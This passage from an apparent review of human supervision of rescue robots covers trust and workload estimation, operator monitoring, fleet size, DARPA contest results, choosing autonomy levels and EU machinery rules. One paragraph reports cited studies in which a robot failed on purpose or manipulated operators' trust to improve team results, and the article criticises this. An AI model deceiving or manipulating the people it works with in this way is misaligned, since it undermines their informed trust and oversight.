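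Performance is 1 when the robot works and 0 when it fails. The program learns the other values separately for each person. For one participant, the bias was −0.0089, a was 0.0153 and c was 0.0029. Three seconds of steady good performance therefore raised this person's expected trust by 0.0064. A failure lowered it by 0.0118 in the first three seconds and by 0.0089 every three seconds after that. At these rates, it takes about 42 seconds of good performance to make up for half a minute of failure.

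The program then corrects its prediction using the operator's behaviour. If the operator takes over, for example, the program raises its estimate of the probability that trust is low, and if the operator presses a "trust gained" button, it raises the probability that trust has increased.

Xu tested this with 21 roboticists, who supervised a simulated drone as it followed roads, forest paths and coastlines. The program learned from each person's first five sessions, then estimated their trust during the next five. Its typical error was 0.16, so it might estimate a trust level of 0.6 as 0.44 or 0.76. An older model had an error of 0.14, but it relied on performance data that a robot in the field would not normally have.

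In a second experiment, the robot slowed down and steered more smoothly when the operator's estimated trust fell sharply, and returned to normal when trust recovered. Xu set the two thresholds for each person from their earlier behaviour. Forty-six people compared a mild version that cut the speed to 80%, a strong version that cut it to 60%, and a robot that did not react. The mild version ranked significantly higher on trust and collaboration combined, although no single measure differed significantly. The strong version was the least trusted, and its slowness frustrated many participants.

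Twelve of them later rode in a self-driving research vehicle. The mild version had no significant advantage there, and the error in estimating trust rose to 0.21. The program had learned their habits from their work with the drone, and Xu suspects that people became more cautious when sitting in an expensive vehicle. A rescue crew would face a similar problem if it trained such a program in drills and then used it at a real collapse.

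It is also unclear how software should use a trust estimate. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) tested a table-clearing robot with 201 people in simulation and 20 in person. The robot built trust by moving low-risk objects first, but it also sometimes failed on purpose to adjust people's trust, because this gave the best results for the team. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), the software deliberately manipulated people's trust under one model of how they respond to distrust. A fire crew that discovered staged failures would have good reason to stop using the robot. Telling operators where the robot is likely to fail would be a more honest way to correct too much trust.

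Newer work adds physiological measurements. *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface* uses them with task performance to estimate trust, but also treats them as signs of load and stress, so a busy operator could appear distrustful.

### Estimating expertise

Software that could tell novices from experts could give novices more help and leave experts alone. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that might reveal expertise, though they have not yet built software to estimate it. They showed 27 people (11 novices, 11 intermediate and 5 experienced) recordings of a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels. In each tunnel, participants could intervene once by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much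 ground the robot covered.

Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to free itself. The robot covered more ground after help from the two more skilled groups than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. In one tunnel, the robot did better without anyone's help.

The timing of interventions would still be a weak basis for judging an individual operator's expertise. The choice of tunnel affected timing about three times as much as expertise did (effect sizes of 0.31 and 0.10 in the study), so an operator may intervene early only because the robot looks stuck. The analysis also treats all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, which makes the difference between the groups look more certain than it is.

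Operators' confidence is a poor guide to their skill. On a scale from 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence at 7.0, experienced operators at 6.8 and intermediate ones at 4.2. Skill also changes with practice, and Jiang and colleagues describe an earlier system that didn't allow for this. It grouped drivers by their completion times and how often they gave commands, then helped them where they were weak.

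### How help changed operators' feelings

*Affective Shared Autonomy* compared how different forms of help affected operators' feelings. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used two robot arms to move blocks and test tubes. The first group had no help. For the second, the software used the geometry of the task to decide when to help. For the third, it estimated the operator's mood from facial video, heart signals and arm movements, and helped when the estimate stayed negative. Participants later watched recordings of themselves and labelled how they had felt.

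| | No help | Help based on geometry | Help based on mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused or happy | 56.7% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| Neutral | 29.9% | 19.6% | 9.9% |
| Stressed, frustrated, tired or sad | 13.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Feeling of control (0 to 10) | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Participants given mood-based help were the most focused and felt the most in control, but they had slightly more bad moments than those given help based on geometry. Mood recognition probably does not explain the difference, because the software's estimates matched participants' own labels only 25.9% of the time. Some people look tense when concentrating, and others smile when confused. The groups may also have differed from the start, because each contained a different set of ten people.

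Several features of the arms would not carry over to a mobile robot. An overhead camera located the objects for the software, which helped by making short movements, each towards one object. A search through rubble has no such list of targets and no obvious point at which to hand back control. When the software moved an arm, the matching handle moved in the operator's hand, whereas an ordinary joystick gives no sign that the robot is steering itself. The estimate also used the movements of both arms, which reveal much more than the movements of a thumb on a joystick.

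### When half the alarms are wrong

Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms, because operators are overloaded only some of the time. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 10% of a mission and a detector is right 90% of the time, whether or not the operator is overloaded. The table shows the expected results of 1,000 checks.

| | Checks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Operator overloaded | 100 | 90 |
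| Operator coping | 900 | 90 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **180** |

Half of the 180 alarms are correct. If the operator were overloaded for only 2% of the mission, 18 of 116 alarms, or about 16%, would be correct.

Waiting for two alarms in a row may not help much, because errors tend to persist. If a dark void widens the operator's pupils, it will do so at every check until the robot drives out. If the errors were independent, the detector would catch 81 of the 100 cases of overload with this rule and raise only 9 false alarms. Extra sensors may not help either, since Vogl warns that one disturbance can change several signals at once.

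If the robot takes over at every overload alarm, it will sometimes take control from an operator who was coping, which can start the same conflict for control as switching based on progress. A crew that turned off automatic takeover for this reason would also lose it when an operator really was overloaded.

### Suggesting a change or asking first

A false alarm does less harm if the response is mild. Vogl distinguishes changes to a display from transfers of control, which are harder to reverse. Hiding unimportant messages for a minute does little harm even if the operator was coping, so weak evidence of overload may be enough to justify it, but taking over the steering needs much stronger evidence.

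Suggesting a switch is less intrusive than making one, and a slow robot usually has time to wait for an answer. The car travelled about 29 metres in the 1.5 seconds before Cabrall and colleagues' software took over, while a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second would cover 75 centimetres in that time. If the operator doesn't reply, the robot can often stop, though not on a slope where it might slide.

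Operators also seem to welcome requests from the robot. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 25 of the 27 participants said they would help if the robot asked, and most preferred it to ask rather than leave them to notice the trouble themselves. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) proposes deciding when the robot should ask based partly on an estimate of the person's trust.

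In the study with two arms, participants concentrated so hard on the camera picture that they overlooked pop-ups announcing help, and minor conflicts over control followed. A sound or a signal within the video might be harder to miss.

### Monitoring the operator's body

These systems need data that many workers would not want their employer to have. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, for example, uses a live dashboard of body signals. *Affective Shared Autonomy* measured breathing with a radar about a metre from the operator's chest. Operators can easily forget the radar is there because it doesn't touch them.

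Study volunteers agree to be monitored for an hour or two, whereas a firefighter whose superior wants the data may not feel free to refuse. Records of strain could help a crew relieve an exhausted operator in time, but they could also affect a promotion or be used to assign blame after a failed search. Operators who fear this may try to look calm or keep facing the screen, which would make the estimates of strain less accurate.

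Crews can make monitoring less intrusive by choosing the least revealing signal that works. Petousakis and colleagues chose head direction partly to avoid putting sensors on the body. Their software needs only the angle of the head, so the control unit could calculate it on the spot and delete the video. A crew could also agree in advance that commanders won't see individual readings and that an operator may turn off the monitoring without giving a reason.

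## Supervising robots that mostly act on their own

The methods described so far mostly assume one operator and one robot. If a robot can drive itself for several minutes, its operator has time to supervise other robots.

### The neglect curve

The number of robots one person can supervise depends on each robot's neglect tolerance. In *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, Crandall and Goodrich plot neglect tolerance as a curve of the robot's effectiveness against, roughly, the time since the operator last attended to it.

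A teleoperated robot can be the most effective, because a person can steer it through situations that software can't handle, but its effectiveness drops almost immediately once the operator turns away. A fully autonomous robot starts out less effective but stays at the same level however long the operator ignores it. A robot that drives between waypoints the operator marks on a map lies between the two. It works well for a while, then becomes less useful as it runs out of waypoints or gets stuck.

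Crandall and Goodrich compare neglecting a robot to controlling it over a time delay. A command to the moon and its reply take about 5 seconds, so a robot whose operator spends 5 seconds on another robot is in much the same position as a lunar rover. Methods developed for long delays therefore also suit robots that the operator has to leave unattended.

Their rule of thumb is that a more autonomous robot can handle fewer kinds of task. They advise designers to improve the robot and its interface so that the curve stays high for longer. The curve is a sketch rather than a measurement, and the same robot would have a different one on each kind of ground. The robot might manage on its own for minutes in a clear corridor but only seconds on loose brick.

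### How many robots one person can run

A common estimate of team size uses two times. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again:

**number of robots = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time**

If a robot can explore on its own for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help, one operator can supervise an estimated (60 + 20) ÷ 20 = 4 robots. After helping the first robot, the operator spends 20 seconds on each of the other three and returns to the first after 60 seconds, when it needs help again.

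This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the robots take turns needing help. Two may get stuck at the same moment, and one then has to wait. If both times vary randomly around these averages, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about 12 seconds with three robots and 21 seconds with four, which is about as long as each of the four would spend receiving help.

The operator also loses track of robots that are out of sight. If the operator needs 10 seconds to work out where a robot is and what has happened to it before starting the 20 seconds of help, the interaction time rises to 30 seconds. The estimate then falls to (60 + 30) ÷ 30 = 3 robots.

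*FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, measured this loss by testing what pilots knew about their fleet. Their scores on the drones' status and safety averaged 0.86 with five drones, 0.63 with a larger fleet and 0.61 with the largest. Their ratings on the Bedford workload scale rose from 4.17 to 5.83 and then 6.33. The average drone covered 39.6 waypoints in the smallest fleet, 38.2 in the middle one and 32.1 in the largest. In the middle fleet, pilots lost much of their awareness while each drone did nearly as much work, so a crew that checked only the waypoints covered would not have noticed the loss.

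### Sixteen search missions

Robinson et al. tested whether an operator still improves the results of robots that can search by themselves. Their robots came from Team CSIRO Data61, which tied for the top score in the 2021 final of the Subterranean Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Each team had one person to supervise its robots underground and scored a point for every object, such as a backpack or a mannequin, that it identified and located to within 5 metres.

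Four of the 16 missions were hour-long runs that the team had already carried out in caves in Queensland. The operators drove by hand for only 3.6% of the time, mainly to send robots to new areas. This raised the question of whether the robots needed an operator at all.

The other 12 missions, each lasting half an hour, took place at a test site in Brisbane. Every course had 16 objects to find. Two operators, each with about 100 runs' experience, supervised three or four robots apiece, some tracked and some four-legged. In six missions the operator could direct the robots or steer them at any time. In the other six the robots explored by themselves, and the operator could only confirm the objects they reported. A safety observer with an emergency stop followed each robot.

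| Course and operator | Objects found with an operator in control | Objects found by robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
| **Total out of 96** | **90** | **79** |

Robinson et al. give the second total as 81, but that appears to include two objects the operator reported after time had run out.

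Seven of the 11 extra objects found with an operator came from a single pair of missions. An added obstacle had left a narrow gap on course 2, and the robots working alone failed to explore much of the area beyond it. The operator thought a short push with the joystick or a couple of waypoints would have solved the problem. In the other five pairs, the robots found 76 of 80 objects with an operator and 72 without. The operator therefore helped mainly by preventing an occasional bad failure. That failure was partly bad luck, since robots working alone later found 14 objects on the same course.

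With an operator in control, the robots made their first find sooner, after 2 minutes 24 seconds on average instead of 3 minutes 2 seconds. But the operator took longer to look at a detection (1 minute 43 seconds, against 1 minute 8 seconds when the robots worked alone) and then to submit it (1 minute 41 seconds, against 31 seconds). If the object were an injured person, the added delay of more than a minute and a half could outweigh the faster first find.

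The order of the missions may explain part of this delay. Every operator first ran a course with full control and then watched the robots search it on their own, so they had already seen many of the objects they were confirming. This could also have made the second mission feel easier.

### What the operators did with their control

When they were free to choose, these operators used supervised autonomy. For 70% of the mission time, the robots carried out tasks or followed priorities that the operator had set, such as exploring one region first. The operators steered by hand for about two minutes per mission, whereas the firefighters in the NIFTi tunnel did about three quarters of their driving manually. The robots in Brisbane were much more capable, but their operators also had years of experience with them, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the robots or the experience made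 the difference.

On NASA-TLX, the operators rated mental, physical and time demands and effort significantly higher when they could direct the robots than when they could only watch. They did not rate their performance significantly better. The ratings come from only two people, and the safety observers relieved them of some worry. One operator said that monitoring the robots without these observers might have been more stressful.

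One operator found watching the robots less stressful than directing them but more frustrating, because of the urge to jump in and help. Some reasons for intervening were sound, such as a narrow gap, a shortage of time or a robot better suited to another part of the course. One operator watched a four-legged robot walk into a grassy area and fall, and would have pulled it back if allowed. Other reasons had less to do with the robots. An operator in a bad mood felt a stronger need to intervene, and one gave "panic" as a reason for switching to the joystick.

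Stepping in could also do harm. An operator who steers one robot can't attend to the others, and may have to choose which of two robots to help. After watching the robots get through a tight doorway on their own, one operator thought taking over would probably have caused more damage. On course 3, the second operator's robots found all 16 objects four minutes sooner without direction than with it.

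After seeing the autonomous missions, the operators said they would rely on the robots more. One recommended that new operators start by watching the robots work, which would let them see what the autonomy can do before they get used to taking over. The operators thought four robots was about the limit for half an hour on a course of that size.

### Autonomy and success in DARPA's contests

The University of Colorado's team came third in the Subterranean Challenge final with four robots and one supervisor. Biggie, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*, report that the supervisor took direct control of a robot only five times during the 60-minute prize run. The robots had to keep exploring when they lost radio contact, so the team built each one to benefit from the supervisor's help but not depend on it.

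However, more autonomy does not always bring more success. In the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, mostly humanoid robots had to drive a vehicle, open a door, turn a valve and cross rubble. An evaluation led by Boston Engineering found that success did not depend on how much autonomy a team used, even though DARPA restricted the communication link, which should have favoured autonomous robots. The top teams differed widely in how much autonomy they used. For walking, the methods in the contest ranged from marking a destination and letting the robot choose its footsteps to placing each footstep by hand.

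Training and technique mattered more, as did previewing movements in simulation. The operator would move a virtual copy of the robot, check the result from several angles, and only then send the command. Highly trained teams that did this were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that did not. The evaluators compared existing teams rather than assigning methods at random, so the better teams may have built better tools. Checking a movement first is especially useful for a humanoid, which can fall if it brushes a door frame.

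The two contests made different demands on operators. A skilled crew that devotes all its attention to one robot can do well with little autonomy, but one person supervising four robots in a cave has to let most of them act alone.

Robot teams have since begun assessing casualties as well. The University of Maryland's RoboScout team won DARPA's Triage Challenge and $1.5 million with drones and Spot robots, according to Violante's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (2026).

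### One operator and a team of robots in a quarry

*MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which robots act alone as far as possible and drop to a lower level of autonomy when they need help. At the highest level, the robots choose their own objectives, such as exploring a spot or measuring a rock, from a shared map. They exchange plans so that two robots don't pursue the same objective. At the middle level, the operator gives one robot a specific task, such as moving to a certain position. At the lowest level, the operator steers the robot directly.

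The researchers tested the system in a Swiss quarry by simulating a search for minerals on the moon. The ground was loose and wet, with snow in places, and water had already disabled one of the five robots. In 40 minutes the two robots with scientific instruments completed 14 of 17 measurement tasks.

The robots worked or planned without help 86% of the time, so each needed the operator for 14% of the time on average. The team-size formula is equivalent to 1 divided by this share, which gives about seven robots. But with four robots, the operator was already busy for 78.2% of the mission, with 31.4% spent steering, 19.5% fixing problems and 27.3% monitoring.

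The gap is largely because the 14% covers only steering and fixing problems. With monitoring included, four robots took up 78.2% of the operator's time, so five would have left almost none to spare. An operator might be able to handle more robots on a mission without technical trouble. The broken robot was the only one that could detect rocks automatically, so the operator had to mark targets by hand.

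Individual robots also varied widely around this average. One needed steering for 0.1% of the mission, while another that had software trouble needed it for 17%. A single unreliable robot can therefore take up as much attention as several reliable ones.

A robot can also be autonomous without achieving much. The 86% includes time the robots spent planning their next objective. Excluding one whose status the software had recorded wrongly, they spent 37.8% of the mission idle or planning. Oberacker and colleagues hope to run about ten robots with two or three operators. That is three to five robots each, close to the limit the operators in Brisbane suggested.

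### Search drones in Colorado

Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder tested levels of autonomy for search drones with 34 people, half of whom had never flown a drone. Aerospace America describes the trials, which ran from June to August 2025. Each participant had 40 minutes to search the campus for six traffic cones, which stood for radioactive debris from a plane crash. They also had to avoid imaginary helicopters, deal with distracting tasks and listen to the radio for clues.

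Participants could fly the drone with a joystick, set waypoints and let the software plan the route between them, or mark which places were worth searching and which were not. In the last case, the software worked out what the places worth searching had in common, such as open trails far from buildings, and planned the search itself.

People who used this highest level had significantly better situation awareness, found more cones and considered the operation less complex. They also liked being able to switch levels. Darren Keralla, a rescue volunteer who has flown drones on about 75 missions, said the automation took over much of the flying and let him concentrate on the overall situation.

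People knew more about the search when the drone did more by itself. This may be because they still decided where to look but no longer had to think about flying. The finding may not apply to a ground robot in a collapsed building, which is much more likely to get stuck and need someone to drive it out. The results also come from a researcher who has founded a company to sell software based on the same ideas. And if participants chose their own level of autonomy, the better searchers may have preferred the map.

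### When the supervisor has to take over

Supervisors have the most trouble when the automation fails. Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, found that more automation improved performance as long as everything worked, and tended to reduce workload. But people with more automation had poorer situation awareness and did worse when it failed. These drawbacks were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

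This supports Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's caution about automating decisions. The Colorado drones may have avoided the problem because people still set the priorities. The meta-analysis covers automation in general rather than rescue robots, so it doesn't show how large the loss would be on rubble.

A takeover is slow because the operator has to notice the problem, work out what has happened, and only then drive. In Brisbane, the operators received no warning when a robot's motor failed. One said they found out only when they returned to the robot and saw that it hadn't moved. If an operator is busy with another robot for 15 seconds and then needs 10 seconds to understand the situation, a robot travelling at 0.5 metres per second would cover 12.5 metres in that time. A robot that detects a problem can stop and wait, which only loses time. The dangerous failures are those it doesn't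 detect, such as misreading the ground ahead.

Operators' manual driving skill can also fade. The most independent robot in the quarry needed about two and a half seconds of steering in 40 minutes, so supervising it gave the operator almost no practice. Yet operators have to take over where driving is hardest. The two operators in Brisbane could free a stuck robot with brief steering partly because they had years of experience. Operators who start with highly autonomous robots may never acquire that skill, and how quickly trained operators lose it is an open question.

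### Keeping the supervisor ready

An alert can help an operator notice a problem sooner, and the operators in Brisbane asked for one. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) presents software that rates alerts from several search drones and tells their operator when a drone is not making progress. The ratings matter because too many alerts also take up the operator's attention. For the Subterranean Challenge final, CSIRO's team had its robots track detected objects on board, which greatly reduced the number of possible finds the operator had to check.

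Sending some information through touch could give the operator less to watch. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) had 18 people monitor a ground vehicle and a drone for hazards, using a visual display, touch signals or both. Whichever signals people used, their workload was linked to how demanding the situation was, which suggests that changing the type of signal won't make a difficult situation easy to supervise.

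An interface can help the operator understand a robot quickly by showing what the robot is about to do. Biggie and colleagues displayed each robot's destination and planned path on the map, so the supervisor could spot a bad route before the robot drove it. This works only while the robot is in radio contact, and a supervisor who is busy with another robot may not look.

Oberacker and colleagues recommend an automatic queue that shows the operator which task is most urgent, and a second person whose only job is to steer robots in difficulty. The queue would save the operator from repeatedly deciding what to do next, but a wrong ranking could leave an endangered robot at the bottom of the list. A dedicated driver would stay in practice, but would still have to find out what had happened to a robot before taking over, so the supervisor would need to explain the situation when handing over the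 controls.

Such systems still need testing with the people who would use them. *Remote Autonomy for Multiple Small Lowcost UAVs in GNSS-denied Search and Rescue* (2025) describes a system that lets one operator supervise several small drones where satellite navigation doesn't work. Its developers planned a simulated rescue with first responders as their next step. A useful trial would include a failure the operator doesn't expect, because a supervisor can appear fully in control until a robot needs help.

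## Choosing and testing the level of autonomy for a rescue crew

No single level of autonomy came out best in all the experiments, because the results depended on the robot, the ground, the task and who was driving. A crew therefore has to compare the options with its own robot and its own operators. It can do so in six steps:

1. **List the functions.** "Driving" is too broad. Steering, setting the flippers, choosing a route, returning to the entrance, mapping and spotting victims are separate functions, and the crew may want a different level of autonomy for each.
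2. **Decide what not to delegate.** The crew should write down its reasons, because a refusal based on poor reliability may lapse when the software improves, while one based on responsibility probably won't.
3. **Pick two or three candidate levels** for each remaining function, always including manual control.
4. **Measure each level.** The operators who will use the robot try every level on the same ground, in varying order. The crew records time, failures, load and what the operators know about the robot's surroundings.
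5. **Let the operators choose.** On further runs they may switch as they like, and the crew records how often they use each function and how often they override it.
6. **Train, then repeat steps 4 and 5.** The crew should also repeat them after a major software update.

For the tracked robot in the corridor, an imaginary crew might reach these decisions:

| Function | Decision |
|---|---|
| Setting the flippers | Test automatic against manual |
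| Driving back to the entrance | Test automatic against manual |
| Steering while searching a room | Test shared control against manual |
| Entering an area that may contain explosive gas | The robot may propose it, but the operator must approve |
| Deciding whether a victim is dead | Never delegate |

In step 4, the crew should keep failures separate from load, instead of combining them in one score as in the flipper comparison.

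### What operators say, what they do and what they should do

Operators' stated acceptance of autonomy (what they say they would let the robot do) can differ from their use of it (what they let the robot do when they have a choice), and only part of that use may be justified. Suppose eight of ten operators say they would use automatic driving. The robot then drives itself for 30% of the mission time, but a tenth of that time is on ground it can't manage. Stated acceptance would be 80%, use 30% and justified use 27%.

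Operators who say they accept an autonomous function but use it less than expected may have been polite, or the function may have disappointed them in practice. The crew can find out which by replaying the video after a run and asking the operator about each override. If the operator took over because the robot was about to tip, the software needs improving. If they wanted a closer look at something, they need an easier way to pause the robot. If they took over out of habit, they may need more practice.

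The crew also has to choose a sensible measure of how much the autonomy is used, because distance and time can give different results. In a trial described below, a robot drove itself for 99% of the distance on an easy course, but the operator was still working the controls for more than a quarter of the time.

### A worked choice

Suppose a crew wants to get its robot to a room at the far end of a building. All the numbers in this example are invented. Driving by hand takes 10 minutes and the operator's full attention. The robot needs 12 minutes to drive itself, during which the operator spends 10% of the time checking on it. In 15% of runs it gets stuck, and the operator then needs another 8 minutes of full attention to recover it by hand. The averages for autonomous driving are

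**mission time = 12 + 0.15 × 8 = 13.2 minutes**

**attention = 0.10 × 12 + 0.15 × 8 = 2.4 minutes**

Autonomy makes the mission 3.2 minutes longer and saves 7.6 minutes of attention. It is the better choice if a minute of attention is worth more than 3.2 ÷ 7.6 = 0.42 minutes of mission time.

The commander can estimate that value by asking how much delay they would accept to free ten minutes of the operator's time. If the operator could use those minutes to search another robot's video, the answer might be six minutes. A minute of attention is then worth 0.6 minutes of delay, and the robot should drive itself. If the operator has nothing else to do, the answer might be one minute, and manual driving is better.

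The failure rate changes the result considerably:

| Runs in which the robot gets stuck | Mission time (minutes) | Attention (minutes) | Autonomy wins if a minute of attention is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.0 | 1.2 | 0.23 minutes |
| 5% | 12.4 | 1.6 | 0.29 minutes |
| 15% | 13.2 | 2.4 | 0.42 minutes |
| 30% | 14.4 | 3.6 | 0.69 minutes |
| 50% | 16.0 | 5.2 | 1.25 minutes |

The commander who valued a minute of attention at 0.6 would choose autonomy at a failure rate of 15% but not at 30%. Cutting the recovery time from 8 minutes to 4 lowers the threshold from 0.42 to 0.32, and so does halving the failure rate. Practice in freeing a stuck robot faster may cost less than new software to make the robot more reliable.

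A crew needs many runs to estimate the failure rate. If the robot gets stuck in 3 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3% to 38%. The threshold could then be anywhere from 0.26 to almost 0.9, so 20 runs would not be enough for this commander to decide.

An average can also hide slow runs. The autonomous runs in the example average 13.2 minutes, but each one takes either 12 or 20. If someone in the far room has air for 15 minutes, manual driving always gets there in time, while autonomous driving is too late in 15% of runs. The crew should then drive by hand, however valuable the operator's attention is.

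### When the operator can't look away

Contrary to the example's assumption, an operator who isn't working the controls may be far from free to do something else. An older trial at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reported in *Reduction of User Interaction by Autonomy* (Morfopoulos, McHenry and Matthies), shows this. One experienced operator drove a small tracked robot eight times, four times over an easy paved course and four times over a shorter, harder one with grass, a kerb and stairs. Half the runs were fully manual. In the others, the operator could pick a direction and distance in the camera picture and let the robot drive there, or let it climb a flight of stairs by itself. The table gives the averages.

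| | Easy, manual | Easy, with autonomy | Hard, manual | Hard, with autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 322 | 363 | 441 | 468 |
| Share of time working the controls | 95% | 28% | 80% | 48% |
| Share of distance the robot drove itself | 0% | 99% | 0% | 79% |

The operator watched the screen throughout every run because the robot couldn't detect drops such as the edge of a kerb and could have driven into the path of a moving car. Autonomy therefore freed no attention, and on these averages it also took longer. If the operator had needed to pay attention only while at the controls, autonomy would have been the better choice on both courses whenever a minute of attention was worth more than about 0.2 minutes of mission time.

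The difference in time between manual and autonomous driving is less certain than the finding that operators watched the robot constantly. In one of the two manual runs on the easy course, the operator drove aggressively and, according to Morfopoulos and colleagues, a little unsafely, and finished in 264 seconds. The other manual run took 380 seconds, slower than both autonomous runs. Newer robots detect obstacles much better, but a crew still has to check whether its operators trust the robot enough to look away. It can do this by giving them a real second job, such as keeping the radio log, and seeing whether they get it done.

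### What standard test courses leave out

A crew can save some work by using a standard test course, where every robot faces the same obstacles, so results from different places can be compared. The US standards institute NIST developed reference arenas for this purpose. Jacoff, Messina and Weiss (2003), in *Intelligent Systems for Urban Search and Rescue*, list the abilities a rescue robot needs: getting through collapsed structures, finding victims and assessing their condition, identifying hazards, mapping the building and communicating with rescuers.

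They count human-robot interaction among the fields that contribute to these abilities, but their list leaves out the operator's workload and willingness to hand over control. A score on a course also depends on both the robot and its driver. A fast time could come from good software or from an expert who has practised on the same ramp many times, and neither would predict how a tired firefighter will do on unfamiliar rubble. If the operator knows the route in advance, as the one at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory did, the course also doesn't test the decision about where to go.

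A crew can add what is missing by moving the victims between runs, limiting the operator's view to the robot's cameras, having a colleague call on the radio, and pausing now and then to ask the operator where the robot is. It should also record any outside help, such as the spotter's guidance in the KHG exercise, because a count of completed missions would not show it.

Chiou and colleagues point out a related weakness in competitions, many of which focus on autonomy and allow an operator little or no part. They suggest giving higher scores to teams that combine manual and autonomous control well, and adding tasks that specifically test how people and robots work together.

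### Settling in advance what the robot may do

Once a crew has chosen a level of autonomy, it still has to decide what the robot should do when something changes. TRADR, a European project on human-robot teams for disaster response, tried to settle this beforehand with working agreements. *Persistent Expectation Management in Human-Robot Teaming (WP5)* (Kruijff-Korbayová, Racioppa and colleagues, 2018) describes the parts of such an agreement. The right-hand column illustrates them with an invented driving rule.

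| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Debtor: who has to act | The robot |
| Creditor: who can rely on it | The operator |
| Condition | The robot tilts by more than 20 degrees |
| Action | Stop and alert the operator |
| Lifespan | Until the end of this mission |

An agreement is accepted once both sides have committed to it, but it becomes active only when its condition is true. In the example, the agreement stays inactive until the robot tilts too far. Team members could use a settings window to accept or change agreements during a mission.

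Agreeing on a switch in advance could also help when the link fails and the operator can no longer consent to one. For example, the operator could agree before the mission that if the link is down for 30 seconds, the robot will drive back to the last place where it had a signal.

The project tested its agreements in Rotterdam with firefighters in 2017, at a fire brigade school in June and at an industrial training plant in November. The agreements covered communication and the division of tasks rather than driving. The software took the operators' workload into account when timing its messages, but a human observer had to judge and enter it. The firefighters thought explicit agreements were important, including with robots. They also said that their content should depend on the mission, task and person, and team leaders differed in what they wanted.

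Mioch, Peeters and Neerincx (2018) report in *Improving Adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation through Work Agreements* that the robot adapted its behaviour as intended and that they used the tests to improve the method. But Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues give no figures on whether the agreements saved time or reduced load, so it is unknown whether a crew with such agreements would let its robot do more.

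Later support for the idea comes mostly from people saying they would accept it. For the master's thesis *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management*, Leijnse (2021) asked 13 professional firefighters and 11 researchers to assess agreements about whom to notify, how to notify them, and when a task should pass from a person to a robot. Leijnse concludes that such agreements would probably improve the team's performance, but the evidence is the participants' ratings and a computer simulation, not a drill with real robots.

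The 2017 tests also suggest that a crew would do better to base its agreements on things the robot can measure reliably, such as tilt, battery charge or the state of the link, than on what the team says. The TRADR software was supposed to follow the mission partly by interpreting the team's speech, but it often failed to do so. The firefighters were improvising in English, which they didn't speak fluently, and didn't keep to the agreed phrases.

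### Training and taking back control

KHG's new operators first drove the robots in a wide open area, then learned to judge distances through the cameras while using the arm, and did a warm-up task before the realistic missions. A crew could introduce each automatic function in similar stages, with operators seeing it work on open ground and then fail on ground it can't handle before they use it in a mission under time pressure. Besides its own response team, KHG trains about 140 people from service companies. For people who operate a robot only occasionally, a function that takes weeks to understand may not be worth having.

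Operators also need practice taking over from the robot. The trainer can make a function fail without warning and measure how long the operator takes to notice, understand the situation and get the robot moving again. The crew can then use this total in place of the invented 8-minute recovery time in the worked choice. Operators who let the robot do most of the driving also need regular manual driving sessions on difficult ground.

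The manual override should be one control that is always in the same place and works in every mode without a menu. Operators also have to know what the robot will do when they take over. For example, if the flippers return to a resting position as soon as automatic control ends, an operator who takes over to save a tilting robot may tip it over.

### Which European rules apply

The European Union's main rules on human control of such robots are in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The UK government plans to bring Great Britain's rules into line with it.

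The European Union exempts machines specially designed for military or police purposes but not those made for fire services, so a fire service's robot is generally covered by the rules. Since most rescue robots come from bomb disposal, a fire brigade should ask the manufacturer whether its model is exempt. Robots for nuclear plants are exempt only if meeting the rules could undermine the plant's nuclear safety. The exemption for research machines covers temporary use in laboratories, so a prototype used at a real fire is unlikely to qualify.

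Several of the manufacturer's duties concern the balance between operator and robot:

- **Stopping.** With few exceptions, a machine needs an emergency stop that works in every mode.
- **Choosing a mode.** If different modes need different precautions, the machine needs a lockable selector with one clearly marked position for each, or another method that restricts certain functions to certain operators. The selected mode overrides all others except the emergency stop. This suits switching by the operator, while a manufacturer whose software also changes modes would have to show how the design complies.
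- **Losing the link.** A broken or restored connection must not create a hazard or prevent the machine from stopping.
- **Load.** Manufacturers must keep fatigue and psychological stress to a minimum, and avoid monitoring that requires long concentration. A robot that its operator never dares to look away from fits this badly.
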